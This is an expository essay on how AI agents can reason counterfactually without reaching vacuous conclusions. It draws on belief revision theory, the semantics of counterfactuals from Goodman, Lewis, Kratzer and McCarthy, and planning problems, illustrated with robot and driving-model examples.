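# Counterfactual reasoning by AI agents: planning, explanation and self-assessment without empty conclusions

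## What a counterfactual query is and how its answer can be empty

Counterfactual reasoning is reasoning about what would happen, or would have happened, if something were different. An AI agent, meaning a program or robot that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, can do this if it has a world model, which is an internal representation of how states of the world follow from earlier states and actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea of a world model to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that living things carry working models of their surroundings and try out actions in those models before acting.

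A counterfactual query has the form "if A were true, would C be true?" or, about the past, "if A had been true, would C have been true?" A is the antecedent and C is the consequent. To infer C from A, the agent nearly always needs further premises, called background facts, such as that the gripper is closed or that wooden blocks slide on this table. Much of the trouble with counterfactual queries comes from how these premises are chosen.

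Agents use the answers to counterfactual queries to choose actions, explain their plans and judge their own performance. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) gives an example of choosing an action, in which a robot arm pushes a red block into a blue one and fails to separate them. Before retrying, the planner looks for the push that would have separated the same blocks, with the same mass and friction. Explanations also involve counterfactuals. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026), a review of robots that explain themselves, classes "Why did I do this instead of that?" as a counterfactual question, because people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of some alternative.

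*Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) describes a way to judge whether a simulated robot needed the recovery manoeuvres its supervisor ordered. Progress after a manoeuvre does not show that the robot needed it, so the method re-runs the recorded episode with that one order replaced by "continue". If the robot now fails or arrives clearly later, the recovery was needed. If it arrives at about the same time, the recovery was unnecessary. If it arrives clearly sooner, or succeeds where the original run failed, the recovery did harm. If both runs fail, the case stays unclear.

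A what-if question helps only if its answer bears on what to do or what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) reports experiments by the psychologist Ruth Byrne in which people who used what-if thinking to form plans later did better in similar situations, while people who dwelt on how things could have been worse did not improve.

### Three questions about one push

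Suppose a robot arm must slide a block to a line ten centimetres away. The table is slick in seven trials out of ten and tacky in the other three, and the arm's camera cannot show which. On a slick table, a gentle push brings the block to the line and a hard push sends it far beyond. On a tacky table, a gentle push leaves the block short and a hard push brings it to the line. The arm's controller is still exploring, and it pushes gently three times in four.

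We answer the question *What will happen?* by predicting from the controller's habits as they are. The block ends on the line in 60% of trials (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3).

The question *What would happen if I pushed hard?* is about an intervention, in which the agent pushes hard regardless of what the controller would have done. The answer is 30%, the share of tables that are tacky.

*I pushed gently and the block stopped short. What would have happened in this same case if I had pushed hard?* This question is a counterfactual in the narrow sense. The short slide shows that the table is tacky, so a hard push would certainly have succeeded.

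The same world model thus gives 60%, 30% and 100%, and all three figures are correct. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) expresses the difference in symbols. Here s is the present state, s′ is the next state, a′ is the alternative action, and ε is the hidden disturbance, an unobserved influence on the outcome (in this example, how tacky the table is). A prediction is P(s′ | s). The answer about an intervention is P(s′ | s, do(a′)), where "do" marks an imposed action. This answer averages over all the disturbances that might occur. The counterfactual is F(s, a′, ε), where F is the mechanism that produces outcomes and ε is the disturbance that did occur. Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie call the three levels seeing, doing and imagining, and picture them as rungs of a ladder.

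Looking up other episodes in which the robot did push hard would not answer the last question, because those episodes had different tables. The Physical Intelligence Team therefore requires the agent to replay the same world and change only the decision. If the question is about grasping an object from another side, the object's motion may change, but its mass, its friction and the lighting must stay the same.

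The question the agent should ask depends on when it asks. Before the push, nobody knows the surface, and the gentle push is the right choice because it has a 70% chance of working, against 30% for the hard push. Afterwards it turns out that the hard push would have worked, but the choice was still right on the information available. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) has a similar toy case, in which a doctor rightly gives a patient a drug because its expected effect is positive, although the patient would have done better without it.

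Knowing the observed outcome helps a great deal, though, in finding out what would have worked. In 35–69% of events on simulated control tasks, the method in *Counterfactual World Models*, which used the observed outcome, found an action that would have reached the goal. A planner that had the true simulator but not the outcome did so in 14–23%.

Philosophers use the word "counterfactual" more broadly than researchers in causal inference do. They apply it to both of the "would" questions and don't require the antecedent to be false. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a doctor can support the claim that Jones took arsenic by saying that, if he had, he would show exactly the symptoms he has. The logical difficulties described below affect both questions.

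### Why the "if" of logic will not do

In elementary logic, "if A then C" is a material conditional, which is false only when A is true and C is false. It is therefore true whenever A is false.

That makes it useless for actions the agent did not take. Because the arm did not push hard, it is true in this sense that if the arm pushed hard, the block reached the line, and also true that if the arm pushed hard, the block stayed where it was. A planner that ranked actions by such sentences could give any rejected action any value.

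An agent that really supposes the antecedent, and reasons on from there, fares no better if it also keeps the fact that the antecedent is false. Three lines suffice:

1. The arm pushed hard. (The supposition.)
2. The arm pushed hard, or the block reached the line. (From 1, since "X or Y" is true if X is.)
3. The block reached the line. (From 2, together with the kept fact that the arm did not push hard.)

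The same derivation would also prove "the block did not reach the line", because no step depends on what the block did. Logicians call this explosion, the principle that a contradiction implies every statement. A conditional is vacuous if it is true only because its antecedent contradicts the premises the agent has kept. A sign of this is that the conditional with the opposite consequent is also true.

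Philosophers have replaced the material conditional with stronger ones. On the most popular account, which goes back to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A were so, C would be so" is true when, among the possible worlds where A holds, C holds in those closest to the actual one. This works well enough for the arm, because it pushes hard in some possible worlds. The conditional is no longer true just because A is false, but in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's statement of the account, it is still true by default when A holds in no possible world. Squaring the circle is impossible, so it follows that if Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have ended world hunger.

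### The match that nobody struck

To remove the contradiction, the agent has to drop more than the fact that directly contradicts the supposition, which for the arm is "the arm did not push hard". It also has a log entry for a gentle push, a reading of the motor current and a block that stopped short. Together with what the agent knows about motors and tables, these still contradict the supposition. The agent therefore has to drop some of this information too, but keep enough of it to reason with.

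*The Problem of Counterfactual Conditionals* (Goodman, 1947) gave this difficulty its classic form. It seems true that a certain unstruck match would have lit if someone had struck it. But striking alone does not light a match. The match must also be dry and well made, there must be oxygen and not too much wind, and the list of conditions has no clear end. So the antecedent has to be combined with these facts from the actual world.

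Why not borrow all the facts except the one that nobody struck the match? Because another fact is that the match did not light. No logical contradiction arises between striking a match and its not lighting, as anyone who has tried it in the rain can confirm, so a test of logical compatibility lets this fact through. The same law about matches now supports two arguments:

- Someone strikes the match; it is well made and dry, and there is oxygen. So it lights.
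- Someone strikes the match; it is well made, there is oxygen, and it does not light. So it is not dry.

Both arguments are valid, and all their background premises are true. The second, which Chateaubriand (2011) sets out in his discussion of Goodman, leads to the false conclusion that striking a dry match makes it wet.

"The match did not light" should not be among the premises, because it would not have remained true if someone had struck the match. Goodman calls a fact that may stay "cotenable". As Chateaubriand restates it, a fact S is cotenable with the antecedent A if it is false that, if A were the case, S would not be. This condition is itself a counterfactual. To find out whether "the match did not light" may stay, the agent must already know whether the match would have lit, which is what it set out to discover, so a program written to this definition would call itself and never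 return.

Most theorists think that the answer to a counterfactual query depends partly on context. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined Caesar in command in the Korean War. Caesar would have used the atom bomb if we have his ruthlessness in mind, but catapults if we have in mind the weapons he knew. An agent would have to infer the relevant context from the purpose of its query. It must also expect that a small addition to the antecedent can reverse the answer. A match that would have lit if struck would not have lit if struck in a room without oxygen. A stored answer to one query therefore may not hold for another query that contains the same supposition.

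Rules for giving up beliefs and structural causal models, in which each variable has its own equation, are both meant to avoid the circularity by specifying in advance what a supposition may change. Some critics reply that the equations are themselves counterfactuals. This objection is serious for a definition of "would", but less serious for an agent, which needs a procedure that halts with a usable answer and can get its equations from another source.

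### Five kinds of empty answer

An empty answer is one that gives the agent no guidance. The kind logicians know best is vacuous truth, but there are at least four others.

1. Everything follows, because the supposition contradicts something the agent has kept. The arm supposes a hard push, keeps its log entry of a gentle one, and can prove both that the block reached the line and that it did not.
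2. Nothing follows beyond the antecedent itself, because the agent has given up too much. Having dropped dryness, oxygen and the chemistry of matches to be on the safe side, it can conclude that someone struck the match and no more.
3. The answer makes itself true, because the agent believes it and so never takes the action. A delivery robot concludes that the left-hand corridor leads to a collision, always turns right, and never meets a case that refutes the conclusion.
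4. The answer leaves out the evidence of the actual case. A car pulled out of a side street while the robot vehicle drove on as usual; asked what the camera would have recorded had the vehicle accelerated, the world model produces a smooth video of an empty junction.
5. The data leave the answer open, because several models fit them equally well and disagree about this one query. Suppose the arm's designers know nothing about slick and tacky tables, only that gentle pushes succeed in 70% of trials and hard ones in 30%. Hard pushes may work exactly where gentle ones fail, or only where gentle ones work too. After a gentle push has failed, the chance that a hard one would have succeeded is 100% on one hypothesis and zero on the other.

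An easy check is to ask for the opposite consequent as well. If C and not-C both come out true, the premises contain a contradiction. If neither does, the agent may have discarded too many premises, but some queries have no definite answer. Nobody can say that a coin would have landed heads had someone tossed it, so the right answer is a probability of one half. The check doesn't catch the problem with the robot in the corridor, because the robot's conclusion is consistent and fits every trip in its records. That problem comes from using the agent's own action as the antecedent.

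It also doesn't help with the missing car, where the answer is consistent and looks convincing. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) could detect the fault only because they worked in a simulator, where they could run the same scene again with the other action. They tested two driving models on 186 cases and scored the videos from 0 (like a run in which the event never happens) to 1 (like the true re-run). The models averaged between 0.24 and 0.38. When the researchers carried over what the camera had recorded after the moment of choice, the same models reached 0.64 to 0.70 without retraining. The cases cover only about a second each, with the other cars on fixed scripts, so they are weak evidence about longer episodes in which other drivers react. The models' makers had nevertheless advertised this ability. Vista's developers,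 for example, based their claim of counterfactual reasoning on videos generated from alternative actions.

More data of the same kind will not close the last gap on the list. *Counterfactual World Models* proves this with two mechanisms. In both, the outcome of one action is a random number U, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome of the other action is also U in the first mechanism, but 1 − U in the second. Each action produces the same spread of outcomes in both mechanisms, so no number of single trials can distinguish them. Yet an agent that has observed 0.9 should conclude that the other action would have given 0.9 under the first mechanism and 0.1 under the second. Choosing between them requires an assumption about how the disturbance enters. Where an agent has no grounds for one, the Physical Intelligence Team recommends that it report its uncertainty, or bounds on the answer,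 rather than a single confident trajectory.

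## Choosing which background facts to keep

A delivery robot turns right at a junction and arrives late. Afterwards it asks whether it would have been on time if it had gone left. Five of its beliefs bear on the question:

- It did not go left.
- The left corridor was clear.
- Its battery was charged.
- It was not on time.
- If it goes left, the corridor is clear and the battery is charged, then it is on time.

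To suppose that it went left, the robot has to drop its belief that it did not go left. It also has to drop one of its four remaining beliefs, because together they conflict with the supposition: the corridor was clear, the battery was charged, the robot was late, and, by the rule, going left through a clear corridor with a charged battery means arriving on time. Dropping any one of the four removes the conflict, so there are four maximal consistent sets. Each is consistent with the supposition but would stop being so if the robot put back anything it had dropped.

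| Belief the robot drops | What it concludes about going left |
|---|---|
| The left corridor was clear | Late, because something blocked the corridor |
| The battery was charged | Late, because the battery was flat |
| The rule | Late, despite a clear corridor and a charged battery |
| It was not on time | On time |

Only one of the four sets implies that the robot would have been on time. The others imply that it would have been late because they still include the fact that it was late, just as keeping "the match did not light" led to the conclusion that the match would have been damp in Goodman's problem. A majority vote would therefore give the wrong answer. If the robot instead accepts only what all four sets imply, it can't conclude whether it would have been on time or late.

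The robot can recover its answer by ranking its beliefs, with rules first, causes next and outcomes last. It starts from the supposition and adds beliefs in this order, leaving out any that contradict what is already there. It adds the rule, then the beliefs that the corridor was clear and the battery was charged. It leaves out "It was not on time" because that contradicts the beliefs already added. The resulting set implies that the robot would have been on time and does not imply the opposite, so the answer is not vacuous.

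The robot gives up its belief in an outcome only if that belief conflicts with something higher up, so if it also believes that the canteen closed at two, it keeps that belief. But somebody has to tell the robot that the lateness is an outcome and the clear corridor is a cause. It cannot learn this from logic alone, because the rule is equally valid in reverse, from "left, charged and late" to "not clear".

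### Why the robot cannot use everything it believes

Adding more background facts to these five beliefs would not necessarily narrow the choice. If the agent may use every truth as a premise, almost no counterfactual with a false antecedent is true.

The linguist Angelika Kratzer (1981) uses a definition that starts with all true propositions and forms every consistent set containing the antecedent A and some of them. "If A were so, C would be so" is true if each of these sets can be extended with true propositions to a consistent set that entails C.

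If "all the propositions that are the case" means literally all of them, a counterfactual with a false antecedent is true only when the antecedent entails the consequent. If A is false and does not entail C, there is a possible world v in which A is true and C is false. The proposition "things are either exactly as they actually are or exactly as they are in v" is true, and it is consistent with A because A holds in v. Since A is false in the actual world, A and this proposition are both true only in v, where C is false. Adding more premises cannot change this, because any set that stays consistent still describes v. The counterfactual "if A were true, C would be true" is therefore false.

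The robot can easily produce such a proposition. "I did not go left, or I went left and fell down the lift shaft" is true, because the robot did not go left. If it keeps this sentence and supposes that it went left, it concludes that it fell down the lift shaft.

The same thing happens in the best-known theory of belief revision, published in 1985 by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson and known by their initials as AGM. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes it, the theory represents an agent's beliefs by a belief set K, which contains every logical consequence of its members. To revise K by a new sentence A, the agent first removes enough beliefs that K no longer implies not-A, then adds A and draws the consequences. To decide what to remove, the agent considers the maximal subsets of K that do not imply not-A. It can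 keep one of these subsets, only what all of them have in common, or what a selection of them have in common.

Keeping only the beliefs shared by all the maximal subsets of K that do not imply not-A discards nearly all of K. Suppose K contains not-A, and take any belief X in K that A does not entail. K also contains "not-A or not-X", which follows from not-A. This sentence does not imply not-A on its own, because A could be true and X false, so at least one maximal subset contains it. That subset cannot also contain X, because the two together imply not-A. X is therefore missing from the intersection. The only beliefs left are those that A entails, so adding A gives only A and its consequences. For example, a robot that used this method to suppose it went left would lose its beliefs about its battery.

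Picking a single maximal subset M has the opposite effect, leaving the agent with a definite opinion on every sentence X. When the robot supposes that it went left, for example, it also decides whether a coin nobody tossed would have landed heads. This happens because K contains not-A, and therefore contains both "not-A or X" and "not-A or not-X". If M contains "not-A or X", adding A gives X. If M lacks it, putting it back would make M imply not-A, since M is maximal. M therefore already implies "if not-A or X, then not-A", which is logically equivalent to "not-A or not-X", so adding A gives not-X.

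Tettamanzi (2019) presents both constructions in lecture slides, states the theorem that picking one subset makes the revised belief set maximal, and objects that intersecting all the subsets leaves far too little. The revised beliefs allow every possible world where A is true if all the subsets are intersected, but exactly one such world if a single subset is picked.

AGM's own operation lies between these extremes. A selection function chooses the best of the maximal subsets, and the agent keeps the beliefs that all the chosen subsets share. The theory's central theorem is that the removals possible in this way are exactly those that satisfy six postulates, for example that the agent removes nothing if it did not believe the sentence. But an agent can satisfy the postulates and still throw away its whole belief set whenever the new sentence contradicts it. Later authors therefore added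 a condition of relevance. They divide the vocabulary into parts so that each belief uses words from only one part, and they protect beliefs in parts that the new sentence does not use. This protects the robot's belief about the canteen's closing time, but it does not settle whether to give up the belief about the corridor or the one about the lateness, because both are in the same part.

### Storing beliefs without their consequences

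All these proofs depend on sentences such as "I did not go left, or I fell down the lift shaft", which the agent believes only because it believes one of the two parts. An agent can exclude such sentences by working with a belief base, which is a set of sentences it holds independently of each other, without their logical consequences. The robot's list of five beliefs was a belief base. The agent then keeps a derived belief only as long as it keeps the beliefs that support it.

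A coin example from the philosopher Isaac Levi, adapted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows the benefit of using a belief base. An agent believes that someone tossed a coin and that it landed heads. It wants to know whether the coin would have landed heads, supposing someone tossed it. A sensible way to find out is to remove "someone tossed it", which also removes "it landed heads", and then add "someone tossed it" back. But an AGM belief set also contains "if someone tossed it, it landed heads", which follows from "it landed heads", and AGM's removal leaves this conditional in place. Adding "someone tossed it" back therefore restores "it landed heads". If the agent instead starts from a base containing only the two original beliefs and some unrelated ones, "it landed heads" does not return, and the question stays open, as it should.

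The drawback is that the answer now depends on how the agent words its beliefs. In a course handout, Nebel, Wölfl and Hué compare a belief base containing the two sentences a and b with one containing the single sentence "a and b". The two bases have the same consequences, but if the agent has to accept not-a, it keeps b in the first case and loses it in the second. So if the robot's log stores "corridor clear and battery charged" as one entry, a robot that supposes the corridor was blocked also loses the information that its battery was charged.

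Sometimes the wording of a belief base usefully records the reasons for a belief. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob infers Smith's vote from the party's support, because he believes she will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it and Bob expects her not to.

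In *On the Semantics of Counterfactuals*, Jackson (1989) develops a semantics in which logically equivalent theories always have the same counterfactual consequences, however they are worded. Whether it is a fault for these consequences to vary with wording seems to me to depend more on where the wording comes from than on principle.

A counterfactual answer can depend on how the background facts are divided into entries. This helps if a designer wrote each entry to stand for a separate piece of evidence, but it is an accident if the entries are whatever a sensor log contained. An agent can test for such accidents by splitting conjunctions, writing out a few derived facts and asking its question again to see whether the answer changes with the wording.

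### Ranking beliefs and protecting them

Even with a base, the robot still has four sets to choose from, so it also needs an order of priority. Gärdenfors proposed ordering beliefs by epistemic entrenchment, which is roughly how useful a belief is in inquiry and deliberation. Agents should give up the least entrenched beliefs first. Natural laws explain more than single facts do, so agents should generally give up single facts before laws.

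The exact rule is that when an agent removes p from its belief set, it keeps another belief q if "p or q" is more entrenched than p. In the corridor example, p is "I did not go left". The robot keeps "the corridor was clear" because it holds "I did not go left, or the corridor was clear" more firmly than "I did not go left". It gives up "I was late" because the only support for "I did not go left, or I was late" comes from its two parts, and both rank low.

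"I did not go left, or the corridor was clear" is another way of writing "if I went left, the corridor was clear". So the entrenchment ordering must already include assumptions about what going left would leave unchanged. Entrenchment lets a designer write Goodman's problem down, but does not solve it.

Putting rules first also has a drawback. Suppose a robot believes that its charger was on all night, that a charger left on all night gives a charged battery, and that the battery was charged. It then asks what would have happened if the battery had been flat. Because the robot keeps the rule over the fact about the charger, it concludes that the charger would not have been on all night. That may be right for a technician looking for the cause of a flat battery. But it is wrong if the robot wants to know what would have happened if someone had swapped in a flat battery, because the swap would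 not have changed whether the charger was on overnight. To answer this question, the robot must treat the swap as an intervention, suspending the rule that normally fixes the battery's state and keeping the other rules.

A cruder alternative to ranking is to hold some sentences fixed. Matthew Ginsberg's *Counterfactuals* (1984), an early theory of counterfactuals for AI, divides the agent's language into sentences whose truth values may change and sentences whose truth values must stay the same. In Quine's example of Caesar commanding in Korea, he uses catapults if only his Roman weapons are fixed, and the atom bomb if only his ruthlessness is. If both may change, the method can return either answer. If both are fixed, no consistent case remains in which he commands in Korea, so both counterfactuals are vacuously true.

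Ginsberg's more practical example is a faulty circuit that adds binary digits. It has two exclusive-or gates, two and-gates and one or-gate. With one of its three inputs on, the sum output should be on, but both outputs are off. Ginsberg holds the wiring and inputs fixed and allows only the assumptions that the gates work to be dropped. The smallest change that explains the observation is a fault in one of the exclusive-or gates, so the method keeps the belief that the and-gates and the or-gate work. If later tests rule out a single fault, the method searches for the smallest combination of faults instead of producing a contradiction.

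Ginsberg admits that the choice of what to protect is heavy-handed, and that he has no method for choosing consistently among the remaining candidates. An agent with protected sentences also needs a policy for suppositions that contradict them. Ginsberg's theory makes every conclusion true in that case. Makinson later proposed a form of revision that rejects any input inconsistent with a set of core beliefs. Rejection is better for an agent because a planner can detect a refusal but can't tell a vacuous "yes" from any other "yes".

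### Premise sets and closest worlds

Kratzer's later work makes a similar division. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on counterfactuals, her premise semantics takes two sets of propositions from the context: non-negotiable facts, such as certain laws, and facts that the agent should preserve as far as it can. A premise set consists of the antecedent, all the non-negotiable facts and as many of the others as can be added without contradiction. There may be several premise sets, and the counterfactual is true if all of them entail the consequent.

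For the robot, the rule is a non-negotiable fact, and the clear corridor and charged battery are facts worth preserving. If the robot's lateness is also worth preserving, there are three premise sets, and they lead to different conclusions. If the context leaves the lateness out, there is only one set, and it entails that the robot is on time. Critics object that the theory does not explain how context determines which facts to preserve.

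David Lewis proved that Kratzer's semantics, which uses lists of premises, is equivalent to a version of his own account, on which C must hold in the closest worlds where A holds. In that version, some worlds may be impossible to compare for closeness. Adam Grove later proved a similar result for AGM. He arranged possible worlds in spheres around those that fit the agent's beliefs, and showed that moving to the nearest sphere containing an A-world gives the same revisions as an entrenchment ordering. An agent designer therefore needs a ranking of either sentences or worlds.

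Lewis at first ranked worlds by their overall similarity to ours. Kit Fine objected with the case of President Nixon, who had a button that would launch nuclear missiles and never pressed it. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world in which he presses it and a short circuit stops the launch is much more like ours than one with a nuclear war. Using overall similarity, the robot would likewise conclude that if it had gone left, a wheel would have jammed and it would still have been late.

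In 1979 Lewis replaced overall similarity with four priorities, in descending order:

1. Avoid large and widespread breaches of natural law.
2. Make the region in which every particular fact matches our world exactly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local breaches of law.
4. Give little or no weight to facts that match only approximately.

The closest world in which the robot goes left is then exactly like ours until just before the junction. A tiny breach of the laws of nature, perhaps in the robot's circuits, makes it turn left. After that, events follow the laws and it arrives on time. Making it late again would take another breach, such as one that jams a wheel. Even then the match with our world would only be approximate, because the robot would still be in a different corridor with different readings in its log. Erasing these differences would require a large breach.

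However, people sometimes do keep later facts fixed. Someone invites you to bet on heads, you decline, and the coin comes up heads. It seems right to say that you would have won if you had bet. But the toss came after the actual world diverged from the one in which you bet, so the fourth priority gives its result little or no weight. Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of such cases.

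The robot's ranking handles this case more easily because it orders facts by what they cause rather than when they happen. The coin landing heads is a cause of winning, so it outranks the fact that you did not win. This is right only if your bet would not have affected the toss. If the person tossing the coin would have thrown it differently with money at stake, we can't keep the result as a background fact.

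### Learning a fact and changing one

So far, supposing something has looked much like learning it. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), Katsuno and Mendelzon argue that agents need both revision, which handles new information about an unchanged world, and update, which handles changes in the world, such as the effects of a robot's actions. They also argue that AGM's postulates need drastic changes to fit update.

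The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between learning more about a situation and learning that it has changed. Its example is a table that holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. If the agent learns that there is a book on the table, it should conclude that there is no magazine. If it learns instead that someone has since put a book on the table, it should not conclude this, because the magazine may be there too.

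The agent begins with two possible worlds, "book only" and "magazine only". Revision keeps only the worlds that fit the new information, which leaves "book only". Update applies the new information to each world separately. "Book only" stays as it is and "magazine only" becomes "book and magazine", so the agent has to allow for both results.

Ordinary language has a similar distinction. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because we know that somebody killed Kennedy and keep that belief while we revise the one about Oswald. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is, as far as we know, false, because it is about how events would have gone without Oswald's shot, and Kennedy might then have lived. An agent that uses revision where it needs update makes the same mistake as someone who concludes, from the fact that Kennedy is dead, that someone else would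 have killed him if Oswald hadn't. A sign of this mistake is that the agent supposes an action didn't happen but still keeps one of its effects as a premise.

Researchers agree less on how update should work than on how revision should. Herzig and Rifi, in *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, compared ten update operations and found that most of them violate most of Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates. They argue that the problem lies in the postulates, all but one of which they consider undesirable.

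### Planning by the nearest world

Planners also have to choose which background facts to keep when they predict the result of an action. When a robot moves an object, it must work out which facts stay the same, which researchers call the frame problem, and which change as a side effect, which they call the ramification problem. Listing every effect of every action is impractical in a complex environment, so Ginsberg and Smith, in *Reasoning about action. I* (1988), proposed computing the effects by finding the nearest possible world. The planner keeps the largest part of its description of the present that is consistent with the action's direct result, then adds that result. It always keeps protected sentences, such as "two objects cannot occupy the same place".

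Winslett (1988), in *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach*, objects that the smallest change to a description need not be the smallest change to the world. Her examples take place in the living room of Aunt Agatha, whose robot Tyro moves things on request. The floor has two ventilation ducts. Each object stands on the floor or on a duct, each duct has space for one object, and the room becomes stuffy if objects block both ducts.

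In one example, the television stands on one duct, the bird cage stands on the other, and a magazine lies on the floor. The description omits the newspaper's location, but it must be on the floor too because both ducts are full. Tyro now moves the television to the floor. The planner keeps "the magazine is on the floor" because that fact is in the description. The description contains no such fact about the newspaper, so the planner allows that it may now be on the empty duct. Winslett accepts that a draught might carry the newspaper there, but objects that the planner does not allow the same for the magazine.

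This planner has too little information, and it can also reach false conclusions. Suppose Agatha asks Tyro to put the television on one of the ducts, and the planner stores "it is on duct 1 or duct 2". She then asks for duct 1, and the planner adds "it is on duct 1". When she asks Tyro to take it off duct 1, the planner drops "it is on duct 1" but keeps "it is on duct 1 or duct 2", because nothing contradicts it. The planner concludes that the television is on duct 2, although the television could be anywhere except on duct 1.

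When an action has several nearest results, Ginsberg and Smith keep only the sentences that appear in all of them. Winslett points out that the planner then has less and less information as it goes on. Storing all the logical consequences of its description does not solve the problem. She proves that when an action's result contradicts a description stored this way, only the protected sentences, the new result and what follows from them remain. The same collapse occurs in AGM when an agent intersects all the maximal sets.

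Her own method changes possible states of the world instead of sentences. For every state that fits the description, the planner looks for states in which the action's result and the protected sentences hold and as few basic facts as possible have changed, so the wording of the unprotected facts makes no difference. But the method still needs a ranking. When Tyro moves the television off its duct, the method gives six possible results, and in some of them the bird cage has moved to the other duct. To get the expected result, in which nothing else moves, the planner has to minimize changes in location first, and then changes in blocked ducts and stuffiness. Causes therefore have to rank above their effects, as with the robot in the corridor.

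### Storing the answers as beliefs

An agent might store the conditionals it has worked out with its other beliefs, using the Ramsey test, named after the philosopher F. P. Ramsey, to decide which to accept. Under this test, the agent accepts "if A, then C" exactly if it would believe C after revising its beliefs to include A. Gärdenfors proved in 1986 that the test is incompatible with some plausible requirements on revision if conditionals belong to the belief set.

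The proof first shows that under the Ramsey test, an agent with more beliefs also has more beliefs after any revision. Suppose a belief set K contains everything in a smaller set G, and that revising G by A gives C. Then G contains "if A, then C" by the Ramsey test. K contains this conditional too, so revising K by A also gives C, by the same test.

Let G contain "the corridor was clear" and leave open whether the battery was charged. Let H contain "the battery was charged" and leave open whether the corridor was clear. Let K include both G and H, and let A be "the corridor was not clear, or the battery was not charged". Under a plausible requirement called preservation, an agent should not give up any beliefs when a new sentence is consistent with them. A is consistent with G, so revising G by A keeps "the corridor was clear". A is also consistent with H, so revising H by A keeps "the battery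 was charged". But revising K by A must keep both sentences, so the revised K contains "the corridor was clear", "the battery was charged", and A, which means that at least one of the two is false. Since A is consistent, revising by it should not have led to a contradiction.

Philosophers have proposed several solutions. Hans Rott suggested that the Ramsey test is not the right criterion for conditionals. Levi kept the test but denied that the conditionals it approves belong in the belief set. The agent can then accept them without treating them as facts about the world, and K no longer has to inherit the conditionals accepted in G and H. An everyday example supports Levi's view. If I stop believing that the man in the next hotel room is deaf, I begin to accept that practising the trumpet at midnight would keep him awake. I have gained a conditional by giving up a belief, which would be odd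 if conditionals were beliefs too. Under Levi's solution, an agent has to recompute its what-if answers whenever its beliefs change, instead of storing them as facts.

The remaining way out is to give up preservation, which update already does. In the example of the table, the news that someone has put a book there is consistent with "either a book or a magazine, but not both", but the agent must still give up that belief. Update also satisfies the condition that led to the contradiction, because it treats each possible state separately. An agent with more beliefs starts from fewer possible states and so has fewer possible results to consider. If the robot updates G by A, it must consider states in which the battery was charged and the corridor was clear, and some of these turn into states where the corridor is blocked. G therefore no longer yields "the corridor was clear", and no contradiction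 carries over to K. The theorem thus allows the Ramsey test when the agent asks what an action would change, but not when it asks what it should believe on learning that something is true.

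## Building a model in which one thing can be changed alone

An agent that keeps its knowledge as a list of beliefs must decide, for each new supposition, which beliefs to give up. Ranking the beliefs helps, but the ranking must already contain assumptions about what the supposition would leave unchanged. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, proposed building those assumptions into the way the agent describes a situation. If the description consists of independent coordinates, the agent can change one and keep the rest.

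The simplest example in *Counterfactuals and Approximate Theories* (1986) is a point in space with x = 1, y = 2 and z = 3. Its distance from the origin is √14, or about 3.7. "If x were 7, the distance from the origin would be 20" is false, because with y and z unchanged the distance would be √(49 + 4 + 9) = √62, or about 7.9. The actual distance is as much a fact as the values of y and z. If all three were in a list of beliefs, the agent could keep the distance and give up y or z, just as it could keep "the match did not light" and give up "the match was dry". In this model it can't, because the distance is not a coordinate and the agent recomputes it whenever a coordinate changes.

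*A Cartesian Product Theory of Counterfactuals* (McCarthy, 1983) gives the general definition. Let a situation have coordinates x₁ to xₙ, and let f be a quantity that depends on them. "If xᵢ were b, f would be c" means that f(x₁, …, b, …, xₙ) = c, with every coordinate except the i-th at its actual value. McCarthy named such sentences after the cartesian product, which is the set of all combinations of coordinate values.

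Not every query has this form. McCarthy declines to interpret the claim that a point P would be 10 from the origin if it were 5 from (2, 2, 2), because no coordinate measures the distance from (2, 2, 2). With his numbers, the claim is false for every such point, because none is more than about 8.5 from the origin. But the question of how far from the origin P would be has no single answer. *Counterfactuals for the Practical Man* (McCarthy, 1990) describes cartesian counterfactuals as a special case of the closest-world account, in which the distance between two worlds is the number of coordinates that differ. By that measure six points tie for closest, because P can reach the required distance by moving either way along any of the three axes. Their distances from the origin range from 3.7 to 7.8. Straight-line distance gives a single closest point, about 6.1 from the origin, but reaching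 it means changing both x and z.

McCarthy was content to leave such queries unanswered, since an agent needs only for a useful set of counterfactuals to have meaning. A planner that gets no answer can rephrase the query.

The answers depend on the choice of coordinates. Suppose a box on a shelf extends from the 2-metre mark to the 5-metre mark. If the agent describes the box by its two ends, then "if the left end were at 4" gives a box one metre long. If it describes the box by its left end and its length, the same supposition gives a box that is still three metres long and ends at 7. The second description suits an agent that can push the box, while the first would suit one that can saw part of it off.

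### Two ski instructors and a videotape

Space comes with convenient axes, but most situations don't. McCarthy's answer is that people borrow the axes from a rough theory of the matter in hand. Two ski instructors watch a beginner fall. One of them believes that he would have stayed up if he had bent his knees. The other believes that bending his knees wouldn't have helped, but that putting his weight on the downhill ski would have. They look at a videotape and agree on which of them was right. (In the 1983 note it is the one who recommended bent knees, and in the 1986 note it is the other.)

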